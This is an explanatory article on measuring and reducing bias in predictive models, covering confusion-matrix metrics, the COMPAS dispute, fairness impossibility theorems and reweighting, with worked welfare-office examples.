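# Reducing bias in predictive models by adjusting training, tuning and thresholds: methods, conflicts between fairness criteria, and documented failures

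## What bias in a predictive model is and how it is measured

A predictive model estimates an unknown fact about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, using records of people whose outcomes are known. Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, interview, treat or investigate. A model is biased if it systematically and unfairly disadvantages some groups. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) distinguish this meaning from statistical bias, which is the tendency of an estimate to be consistently too high or consistently too low, and from discrimination, which is a legal finding. In European Union law, a gap between groups does not by itself amount to discrimination, but it can be enough to shift the burden of proof onto the organisation.

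The groups differ in a protected attribute, such as sex, race, age or nationality. To measure bias, an analyst counts the model's right and wrong decisions separately for each group and compares the counts. Several ways of comparing them are reasonable, and they can lead to different conclusions, even about which group is treated worse.

### From past records to a decision

A welfare office that wants to find benefits it has paid in error can train a model on its files on past recipients, each of which includes the result of an investigation. Each file becomes a training example with features (such as income, household size and length of the claim) and a label, which is 1 if investigators found an overpayment and 0 if they did not. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the model's output with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the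 total error, until the error stops falling. The trained model then uses a new person's features to calculate a score, which is higher for people who resemble past cases labeled 1.

A model's score leads to a decision only once somebody sets a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) writes the rule as R > t, where R is a person's score and t is the threshold above which the model selects them. Lowering the threshold catches more of the true cases but also more people who did nothing wrong. The budget often determines where the threshold goes. For example, an office with enough investigators for 620 cases sets it so that 620 people score above it.

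"Positive" means selected by the model, whether or not selection is good for the person. The positive result can be the opposite of what a reader expects. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, counts "predicted to succeed" as the positive result, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. If "at risk" were the positive result, the same student would be a false negative. A statement about false positives is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what selection does to the person.

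### Where unequal results come from

A label records what somebody noticed and wrote down, which may differ from what happened. *Bias and Fairness*, by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, gives the example of a model that is meant to predict new crimes but uses new arrests as its label. If the police watch some groups more closely than others, the model partly learns where the police go. Health records have the reverse problem, since patients who rarely see a doctor go undiagnosed and are recorded as healthy.

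Groups can also differ in their base rate, the share of people for whom the outcome is true. In Adult, a 1994 US census data set that much of this research relies on, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. A model that predicted high earnings with no mistakes would still select men almost three times as often as women.

Bias can also arise when the training data include few members of a group, because the model may fit the majority's patterns and miss the minority's. Some outcomes are missing from the data entirely. Rodolfa and colleagues point out that a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge granted bail. Small errors in data preparation can also remove members of a group, for instance when a loading step drops every name with an accent.

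Deleting a protected attribute from the data seldom removes bias, because the model can reconstruct the attribute from proxies. These are features that stand in for it, such as postcode, occupation and browsing history. Hardt and colleagues call them redundant encodings.

To test how much each source of bias matters, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged training data in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They used seven public data sets on income, crime, employment, credit and medical images. One data set was used with two different protected attributes, making eight comparisons. In all eight, being selected benefits the person or is associated with better treatment, and the features did not include the protected attribute. The researchers left the test data intact and measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share selected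 among people for whom the outcome is true.

Deleting the entire disadvantaged group from the training data widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. Wrong labels widened it far more. In the Adult dataset, the gap between men and women started at 8 percentage points. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 21 points, and so did relabelling one in five of the high-earning women as low earners. Relabelling all the high-earning women raised it to 55 points.

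The effect of wrong labels depended on proxies, the features from which a model can infer the protected attribute. In the Adult data set, a second model could infer a person's sex from the other features with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In the two data sets where such inference was weakest, at about 0.7, even complete mislabelling did not significantly change the gap. Removing the features most closely tied to the protected attribute also reduced the effect of the wrong labels.

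This is good evidence that more data on a group does not remove bias if the labels are wrong, but weaker evidence that having little data on a group is harmless. On these benchmarks, much the same features seem to predict the outcome in both groups, so a model trained on one group works on the other. If a disease presents differently in women, for example, leaving women out of the training data should do more harm. The artificial label errors also all ran in one direction. With real data, an analyst has no clean version for comparison, and Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell a corrupted record from an accurate record of a real difference between groups. If the test data contains the same wrong labels as the training data, testing will not reveal the errors.

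### What a developer can adjust

Four things are open to adjustment, and two lines of notation are enough to locate them. Training looks for the model f that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ · loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · gap

The model then selects a person if f(x) > t.

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of training example i, and the loss is the penalty for predicting that example badly. The sample weight wᵢ sets how much the example counts. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1 and has no second term. Before training, a developer can raise the weights of some examples. During training, the developer can add the second term, which penalizes the model for a gap between groups; λ sets the strength of this penalty. After training, the developer can change the threshold t for everyone or for one group only.

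Hyperparameters are settings, such as the depth of a decision tree or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), that determine which models the search can reach. They are harder to place in this sequence because the developer fixes them before each training run but chooses among them afterwards by comparing the finished models. The weight λ is also a hyperparameter.

Researchers usually sort corrections into pre-processing (changing the data), in-processing (changing the training objective) and post-processing (moving thresholds). *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Hort and colleagues of 123 publications on the first approach, 212 on the second and 56 on the third, with some overlap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes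 their practical trade-offs. Changing the data works with almost any kind of model but may destroy legitimately useful patterns. Changing the objective tends to give the best balance between accuracy and fairness but ties the developer to particular types of model. Moving thresholds requires no retraining, so it suits a system that is already in use or that a supplier keeps closed, but it may make the predictions worse. None of these approaches corrects a wrong label in the data.

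### The confusion matrix and the fairness criteria

Once a threshold is in place, every person falls into one of four cells. Together these make up the confusion matrix.

| | Outcome true | Outcome false |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not selected | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

All the usual measures are fractions calculated from these cells, and they differ mainly in which people are counted in the denominator. In the table, n is the size of the whole group.

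| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | Share of the group for whom the outcome is true |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | Share of the group that the model selects |
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share selected among people for whom the outcome is true |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share selected among people for whom the outcome is false |
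| False positive share | FP / n | Wrongly selected people as a share of the whole group |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share selected correctly among people selected |

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these numbers to be the same in every group. Here, D = 1 means the model selects a person, Y = 1 means the outcome actually occurs, and G is the person's group.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b). It detects when one group receives a benefit less often, or a burden more often, than another, whatever the reason. It suits decisions about a scarce benefit to which the groups have an equal claim. It also suits cases where nobody trusts the labels, because the formula doesn't use the outcome Y. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the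 other, as long as the selection rates match. They also object that even a perfect predictor fails the criterion when base rates differ.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). It addresses the harm of false negatives, where people who should have been selected are missed. It fits medical care best. In an example from Grazioso and colleagues, a test finds 90% of the sick people in one group and 60% in another. A sick member of the second group is then four times as likely to go untreated.

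A false positive is the worse error when selection leads to investigation or imprisonment. The corresponding criterion requires equal false positive rates, so that innocent people run the same risk of selection whatever their group: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b). Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so it suits decisions in which both errors do serious harm. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage because the criterion can be met by predicting well for everybody. However, if the labels are biased, a predictor that reproduces them perfectly also satisfies the criterion.

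Equality of precision, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b), means that people the model selects are equally likely to be true positives in both groups. One minus precision is the false discovery rate, the share of selected people whom the model selected wrongly. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), precision is called hit rate in predictive policing and click-through rate in online advertising. If precision is lower for one group, officials who act on the model needlessly bother a larger share of the people selected from that group.

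Calibration within groups applies to the score before any threshold. It requires that P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = r for every score r and every group a. For example, in each group, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome. Calibration matters most to someone who reads the score as a probability, such as a doctor considering a treatment or a bank setting an interest rate.

The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but the two can differ widely. Rodolfa and colleagues imagine a town where the courts have jailed 100 of the 1,000 members of a small group, 10 of them wrongly, and everyone else in the group is guilty but free. In a larger group of 3,000, the courts have jailed 300, 30 of them wrongly, and everyone else is innocent. Both groups have a precision of 90% and a false positive share of 1%, because the share divides the wrongly jailed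 by all members of the group. The false positive rate divides them by the innocent members only, so it is 100% in the small group, where all 10 innocent members are in jail, and 1.1% in the large group, where 30 of 2,730 are.

The share has the practical advantage that an office can calculate it from its own investigations, since it requires only the number of flagged people who turned out to be innocent. The false positive rate also requires the number of innocent people nobody investigated, and the true positive rate requires the number of offenders nobody caught. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore suggest using the share when the size of the innocent population is uncertain.

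They also advise comparing true positive rates when a programme can reach only a small part of the need. Suppose a food subsidy reaches 4% of the hungry families in one group and 2% in another. The shares missed, 96% and 98%, look almost equal, although hungry families in the first group were twice as likely to get help. Where need varies between groups and can be measured, true positive rates are also a better guide to how a scarce benefit is distributed than selection rates alone.

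The choice of measure therefore depends on which error does the most harm, and this varies by field. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) treats false positives as the most harmful error in lending, where they are loans that the borrower cannot repay, and suggests that false negatives may well be the most harmful in diagnosis. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, and the duties for a long list of uses apply from 2 December 2027. Grazioso and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how to measure bias. Amsterdam had to choose a measure itself when it built a welfare model in 2023.

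### One model, two groups

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to score 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The office investigates everyone the model scores above a single shared threshold, and being flagged this way is a burden. The office has overpaid 400 people in A and 200 in B, so the base rates are 40% and 20%. In A, the model flags 300 people who were overpaid and 120 who were paid correctly. In B, it flags 120 who were overpaid and 80 who were paid correctly.

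| Measure | Group A | Group B | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 420 / 1,000 = 42% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | A |
| True positive rate | 300 / 400 = 75% | 120 / 200 = 60% | A, whose overpaid members get away with it less often |
| False positive rate | 120 / 600 = 20% | 80 / 800 = 10% | A |
| Precision | 300 / 420 = 71.4% | 120 / 200 = 60% | B |
| False positive share | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 80 / 1,000 = 8% | A |

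Innocent members of A can correctly complain that they are twice as likely to be investigated as innocent members of B. Members of B can reply, also correctly, that the office acts on weaker evidence when it investigates them, since two in five investigations in B find nothing, compared with two in seven in A.

Even the measures that show a gap in the same direction show gaps of different sizes. A's false positive rate is double B's, but its false positive share is only one and a half times B's. The share equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and a smaller proportion of A's members are innocent (0.20 × 0.60 = 12% for A, 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% for B).

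The size of the disparity also depends on whether the comparison uses the people a model finds or the people it misses. The four-fifths rule, a common US test, treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of another group's. If the same cut-off were applied to true positive rates, this model would just pass, because its rates are 60% in B and 75% in A, a ratio of exactly 0.8. But the model misses 40% of the overpaid people in B and 25% in A, so B's miss rate is 1.6 times A's.

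The difference in precision can arise even if the scores mean the same thing in both groups. Suppose every flagged person has a score of either 0.75 or 0.5, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. If A has 360 people at 0.75 and 60 at 0.5, then 270 + 30 = 300 of its flags are correct. If B has 80 at 0.75 and 120 at 0.5, then 60 + 60 = 120 are correct. These figures match the table. In this example, B's precision is lower only because a larger share of its flagged members have scores close to the threshold.

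All these rates have sampling error, which grows quickly as groups shrink. If a model finds 15 of the 25 true cases in a small group, its measured true positive rate is 60%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Ferrara shows that audits with a fixed cut-off often flag this kind of noise in small groups, such as older women of one nationality, and miss real gaps in large ones.

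If the same numbers came from a model that flags people for a home visit from a nurse, and the "true" cases were people who need one, group B would be worse off on selection rate and true positive rate. Nurses would visit 20% of B's members, against 42% of A's, and would miss 40% of those in need in B, against 25% in A. A's higher false positive rate, which was a serious problem when the flag meant an investigation, would now mostly mean that some healthy people in A had a visit they did not need. The office cannot equalise every measure, because an imperfect model cannot meet all the criteria at once when base rates differ.

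## Why the fairness criteria conflict

The best-known conflict between fairness criteria arose over COMPAS, a program that gives US criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of a new arrest. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so a high score was a burden. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with defendants' records over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest and gives these figures:

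| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| True positive rate | 1,369 / 1,901 = 72% | 505 / 966 = 52% |
| Precision | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both races. In a separate reply, Flores and colleagues showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest regardless of race.

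Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked ProPublica's data and found that both sides had reported correct figures. The scores were approximately calibrated and precision was about equal at any cut-off of 4 or more, but the error rates differed at all cut-offs. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the dispute to before COMPAS, in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

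### The equation that links the error rates

Chouldechova explained the COMPAS result with an equation that holds for every group, where p is the group's base rate:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The equation follows from the confusion matrix. The first factor is the number of people for whom the outcome is true, divided by the number for whom it is false. The second is false positives divided by true positives. The third is true positives divided by everyone for whom the outcome is true. When the three factors are multiplied, most of the terms cancel, leaving false positives divided by everyone for whom the outcome is false, which is the false positive rate. The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works, so the equation also applies to a judge's decisions.

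If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors are identical, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the base rates do.

For COMPAS the equation gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would make the black rate 1.63 times the white one. The higher true positive rate for black defendants multiplies that by 1.38, and the slightly better precision reduces it by 15%. So equal precision guaranteed some gap in the error rates, but not one this large.

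The welfare office with groups A and B, whose base rates are 40% and 20%, faces the same constraint. Suppose A's results stay as they are and the office can choose what to equalise in B:

| | Group A | B with equal error rates | B with equal precision and true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 of 400 | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 of 600 | 160 of 800 | 60 of 800 |
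| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 71.4% | 48.4% | 71.4% |

If error rates are equal, more than half of the investigations in B find no overpayment. If precision is equal instead, innocent members of A are 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as innocent members of B. The office cannot equalize both precision and false positive rates here, because with 160 wrong flags in B it would need 400 correct ones to match A's precision, and it has overpaid only 200 people in B.

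*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) shows how retuning a model to meet one fairness criterion can violate another. In its invented example, a model predicts who will fail on parole. Half of the women fail, and the model is wrong about 40% of the women who fail and 40% of those who succeed. The same number of men succeed, but twice as many fail. The model's error rates for men are also 40%, but 57% of the men it predicts will succeed actually fail, compared with 40% of the women. Retuning the model for men lowers that share to 40%, but it also cuts their false negative rate from 40% to 20%. The model then correctly identifies 80% of the men who will fail, but only 60% of the women.

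*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual two exceptions to the equation, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. An imperfect model can also be an exception if it never flags anyone wrongly. Its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and its true positive rates can be equal even though it misses people. Few real models come close to avoiding false positives entirely.

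### The same conflict in scores

Moving the threshold cannot solve the problem, because a version of it applies to the scores themselves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two, which they call balance, require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not.

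The proof needs only two equations. Under calibration, ten people with a score of 0.7 include seven true cases, and their scores also add up to seven. Adding up over all scores, the total score in a group equals its number of true cases. Let y be the average score of overpaid people and x the average score of everyone else. Balance means that x and y are the same in A and B, so:

- Group A: 600x + 400y = 400, which gives x = ⅔(1 − y)
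- Group B: 800x + 200y = 200, which gives x = ¼(1 − y)

Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0. Every overpaid person then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The simplest gives everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but does not help decide whom to investigate.

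The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the scorer knows the true probability for every combination of features, so better estimates of those probabilities do not remove the conflict.

### Conflicts with demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate, which is 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B, but demographic parity, applied to scores, requires the two averages to be equal.

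It also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, the selection rates differ by

(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With base rates of 75% in A and 20% in B, the difference in flag rates is 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11, which matches the 42% of A and 31% of B that the model flags. The difference disappears only if the true and false positive rates are equal, meaning the model flags overpaid people no more often than anyone else. Smola and Smola prove more generally that when base rates differ, a score that meets both criteria carries no information about the outcome.

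Weaker pairs of criteria are compatible. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The school wants to select privileged and underprivileged pupils at equal rates (demographic parity) and to miss equal shares of those who need help (equal opportunity). No theorem rules out meeting both criteria. If groups A and B were pupils, a model could select 360 from each, including 300 of the 400 in A who need tutoring and 150 of the 200 in B. The false positive rates would then differ, at 10% for A and 26% for B. A school may well accept that difference when selection means an offer of tutoring.

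### What the theorems leave possible

Better data can narrow the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision at the same time, although the theorems prevent all three from reaching zero together. The office's original model correctly flagged 300 people in A and 120 in B, and wrongly flagged 120 in A and 80 in B. Suppose better data let it find 30 more of the overpaid people in B and avoid wrongly flagging 12 people in A. The gap in true positive rates would fall from 15 percentage points to zero, the gap in false positive rates from 10 to 8, and the gap in precision from 11 to 8.

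Bell and colleagues argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable in some settings. They derive a formula for error rates and accuracy that lets a developer check whether any combination falls within the chosen tolerances, using only those tolerances and the base rates. For precision they had to search numerically. With a small margin, they found many models that approximately equalised false positive rates, false negative rates and precision, even when base rates differed moderately, and experiments on five real data sets supported this. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a finished model's output to reduce violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at the same time. In the paper's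 experiments, the method reduced performance only slightly.

Bell and colleagues also found that approximate fairness can be easier when a programme selects fewer people. Part of the reason is that false positive rates fall when fewer people are selected, so the gap between groups can fit within a tolerance set in percentage points even if the relative difference is large. Suppose the welfare office can investigate only enough people to find 20% of the overpaid in each group, with a precision of 71.4% in both. It wrongly flags 32 of the 600 innocent people in A and 16 of the 800 in B. The false positive rates are 5.3% and 2%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. But innocent people in A are still 2.7 times as likely to face investigation, as before, because that ratio depends only on the base rates when precision and true positive rates are equal across groups.

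Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate theorem too: as the permitted violations shrink towards zero, the data must come closer and closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues, since the two results concern different sizes of tolerance. Smola and Smola put a number on the trade-off between demographic parity and equalized odds. In each group,

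|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (S + E) / |difference in base rates|

where S is the gap in selection rates and E is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. With base rates 20 points apart and a tolerance of 5 points for both S and E, the limit is 50 points. A model with rates of 75% and 20% is 55 points apart, so it exceeds the limit. If the base rates were only 10 points apart, the limit would be 100 points and would exclude nothing.

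A developer can also keep calibration exact and give up only one of the balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show how in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), though they consider the result unsatisfactory. Suppose calibrated scores average 0.7 for overpaid people in A and 0.5 for those in B. To equalize these averages, an office that cannot improve the scores in B has to make those in A worse. The method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of A, here two in every three, with the group's base rate of 0.4, which lowers the average for overpaid people in A to 0.5. But the average for innocent people in A rises from 0.20 to 0.33, while B's stays at 0.125, so closing the gap between overpaid people nearly triples the gap between innocent people. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can do better if the original scores are the best available, and they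 suggest that in practice it may be wiser to choose one goal.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way round part of the conflict by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions. Groups A and B show how it works. Start with decisions that have rates of 75% and 20% in both groups, and give each person the share of overpaid people among those in their group who received the same decision:

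| | Score if flagged | Score if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 / 420 = 0.71 | 100 / 580 = 0.17 |
| Group B | 150 / 310 = 0.48 | 50 / 690 = 0.07 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. A single threshold of 0.4 reproduces the original decisions, with equal error rates. Any threshold between 0.17 and 0.48 would also work, but at 0.5 the office would flag nobody in B. In general, a single threshold works only if, in each group, the share of true cases is at or above the threshold among the people selected and below it among the rest. More informative data make this easier.

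At a threshold of 0.54, the method removed the racial gap in the COMPAS scores' error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and bills. They required only equal true positive rates, so that people who could pay had the same chance of a loan whatever their education. The rate rose from 66% to 73% for the less educated group and fell from 80% to 73% for the more educated one. The lender's losses rose by about 3%. Among less educated people who could not pay, the share who got a loan rose from 26% to 34%.

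None of this contradicts the theorems, because flagged people in B still have a lower average score than flagged people in A, and Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions still fail. The threshold is the same for everyone, but the score now depends on the person's group, and the full method assigns some scores partly at random.

### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

Smola and Smola proved that if the data of two groups differ at all, then for any finite list of fairness criteria that a model passes, there is another that it fails. This holds even when the groups' base rates are equal. For example, suppose 20% of each group scores above 0.5. The groups may still have different shares above 0.7. Adding a test at 0.7 leaves 0.8 unchecked, and so on.

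The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures the difference along one direction, and the model passes if the vector has no component in that direction. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so a nonzero vector can be perpendicular to all of them. A new criterion that measures along the vector's direction then detects the difference.

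"Fairness" here means that the groups' data have identical distributions, a far stricter standard than most people ask for. The extra criterion could concern something harmless, such as the day of the week people file their claims. The theorem gives good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness based on a list of passed tests, but it does not show that an important injustice remains. If the criteria are well chosen, the remaining difference between the groups shrinks as the list grows. On the COMPAS data, the two mathematically best criteria left a difference too small to measure. The framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and leaves out definitions of fairness that compare individuals or trace causes.

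### Which criterion should take priority

Philosophers disagree about which criterion to give up, and the question can't be settled mathematically. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, defends calibration with an example about caving. The organisers of a trip must exclude people over six feet tall, but they know only the length of each person's stride. A given stride means the same chance of being too tall for men and women. The organisers exclude everyone with a long stride, which wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 shorter men and 20 of the 100 shorter women. The false positive rates are 50% for men and 20% for women, although nobody has overestimated men's height. Long argues that to equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

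Long also imagines that a high COMPAS score brings a cash payment instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would then require black defendants to reach a higher score than white defendants to get the money. Another, more practical argument for calibration is that if a score of 7 meant different risks for different races, a judge would have a reason to consider race when reading it.

Reich and Vijaykumar's construction is a counterexample to Long's claim that equal false positive rates always require different thresholds. But it does little to weaken the moral argument, because their method merges scores differently in each group, so two people with the same estimated risk based on the full data can still receive different decisions.

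A more serious objection is that calibration is a weak requirement. If the welfare office gave every member of A a score of 0.4 and every member of B 0.2, its scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.3, it would investigate everybody in A and nobody in B. Long answers that calibration is necessary for a fair procedure but not sufficient, since the procedure must also give proper weight to the interests of the people it may misjudge. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, doubt that it is always necessary. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which involves treating people worse because of their group. In one of their examples, a recommendation system with miscalibrated scores leaves one group worse off and so discriminates. In another, a decision-maker also uses miscalibrated scores, but the error rates are equal and neither group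 is worse off as a result.

The argument for equal error rates is that unequal ones harm innocent members of the higher-scoring group, who, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Chouldechova shows how this can affect sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, the group with the higher false positive rate serves longer on average, by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures and an extra 12 months for a high-risk label, black defendants who were not rearrested would have served 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

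Critics answer that a false positive rate depends partly on who else is in the group. If 400 more innocent people with very low scores joined group A, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to 12%, but the 120 innocent people already under investigation would be no better off. Loi and Heitz accept that equal error rates cannot be required in every conceivable situation. They note that a narrower claim can still be defended, that unequal rates are unfair when they reveal that the decision-maker treats wrongful punishment as less serious for one group than for another. On that view, an error gap is a reason to examine how the office set its thresholds but is not enough to condemn the model.

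The strongest argument for demographic parity is that it does not depend on the labels. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use it. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The main objection is that even a perfect model fails it when base rates differ. If the welfare office had to investigate 310 people in each group, at least 110 of its investigations in B would find no overpayment, because it has overpaid only 200 people in that group.

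Defenders of parity can reply that the recorded difference in base rates may not be real. ProPublica judged COMPAS against arrests, so part of the gap between 51% and 39% may come from policing. If the true base rates were equal, the criteria would conflict only in the recorded data. But parity is the right correction only if none of the gap is real, and no one can establish that from the same records.

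Choosing a fairness criterion by how the model will be used does not always work either, because some uses fit more than one of the categories in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A welfare office may see an investigation as a second look at a file, where equal false negative rates may matter most. But an innocent claimant experiences the same investigation as an intrusion by the state, closer to detention, where equal false positive rates matter most.

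## Reweighting the training examples

Once an office has decided which gap to narrow, it can start by reweighting its data. Reweighting changes how much each past record counts during training, without changing the record itself. Amsterdam used it to correct its 2023 welfare model.

### How weights change the model

A mistake on an example with a sample weight of 2 adds as much to the total loss as the same mistake on two ordinary examples. Logistic regression, for instance, multiplies each of a person's features by a parameter, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. At each training step, example i moves the parameters in proportion to

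wᵢ · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · xᵢ

Suppose the model gives an overpaid person a score of 0.4, an error of 0.6. With a weight of 1.5, that person's example moves the parameters as far as an error of 0.9 would, and the finished model gives higher scores to people with similar features. A decision tree adds up people's weights instead of counting people. If a branch ends with five overpaid people and five others, its score is normally 0.5. With weights of 1.5 for the overpaid people and 0.875 for the others, the score is 7.5 / 11.875 = 0.63.

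The usual rule for choosing the weights comes from Kamiran and Calders, who called it reweighing:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each example's weight is the share of examples that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1. The *Reweighing* tool in the AIF360 software library calculates the weights once the developer has named the groups.

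In the welfare office's files, groups A and B have 1,000 members each, with base rates of 40% and 20%, so 30% of all recipients were overpaid.

| | Actual cases | Cases if group and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, overpaid | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| A, paid correctly | 600 | 700 | 1.17 |
| B, overpaid | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| B, paid correctly | 800 | 700 | 0.875 |

After weighting, each group counts as 300 overpaid people and 700 others, a base rate of 30%. The total weight of each group and the overall base rate stay the same.

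### Why balanced data do not guarantee fair decisions

In the weighted data, knowing a person's group no longer helps to predict the label. But the fairness criteria apply to decisions about actual claimants, who are not weighted. Reweighting also leaves the labels unchanged, so a model that predicted them perfectly would still flag 40% of A and 20% of B.

An imperfect model can also keep making more errors in one group, because the weights depend only on group and label. They do not change how income or household size varies among the overpaid members of each group. If overpayments are easier to recognise in group A, the model will still find a larger share of them there.

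Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give a formula for the effect on a logistic regression that includes the group as a feature. With enough data and a model of the right form, the weights shift the log-odds of everyone in a group, ln(p / (1 − p)), by

log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

The reweighting multiplies the predicted odds of overpayment by 0.64 for members of A and by 1.71 for members of B. A claimant with a 50% chance of having been overpaid scores 0.39 in A and 0.63 in B. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the office would flag members of A whose real chance is above 61% and members of B whose real chance is above 37%. For this kind of model, reweighting has the same effect as setting a different threshold for each group.

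Suppose, as before, that everyone the office flags has a calibrated score of 0.75 or 0.5. The threshold is 0.45, and everyone else scores too low for the shift to matter. In A, the 60 people at 0.5 drop to 0.39 and are no longer investigated. In B, the same 200 people remain flagged.

| | A before | A after | B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 42% | 36% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
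| False positive rate | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Precision | 71.4% | 75% | 60% |

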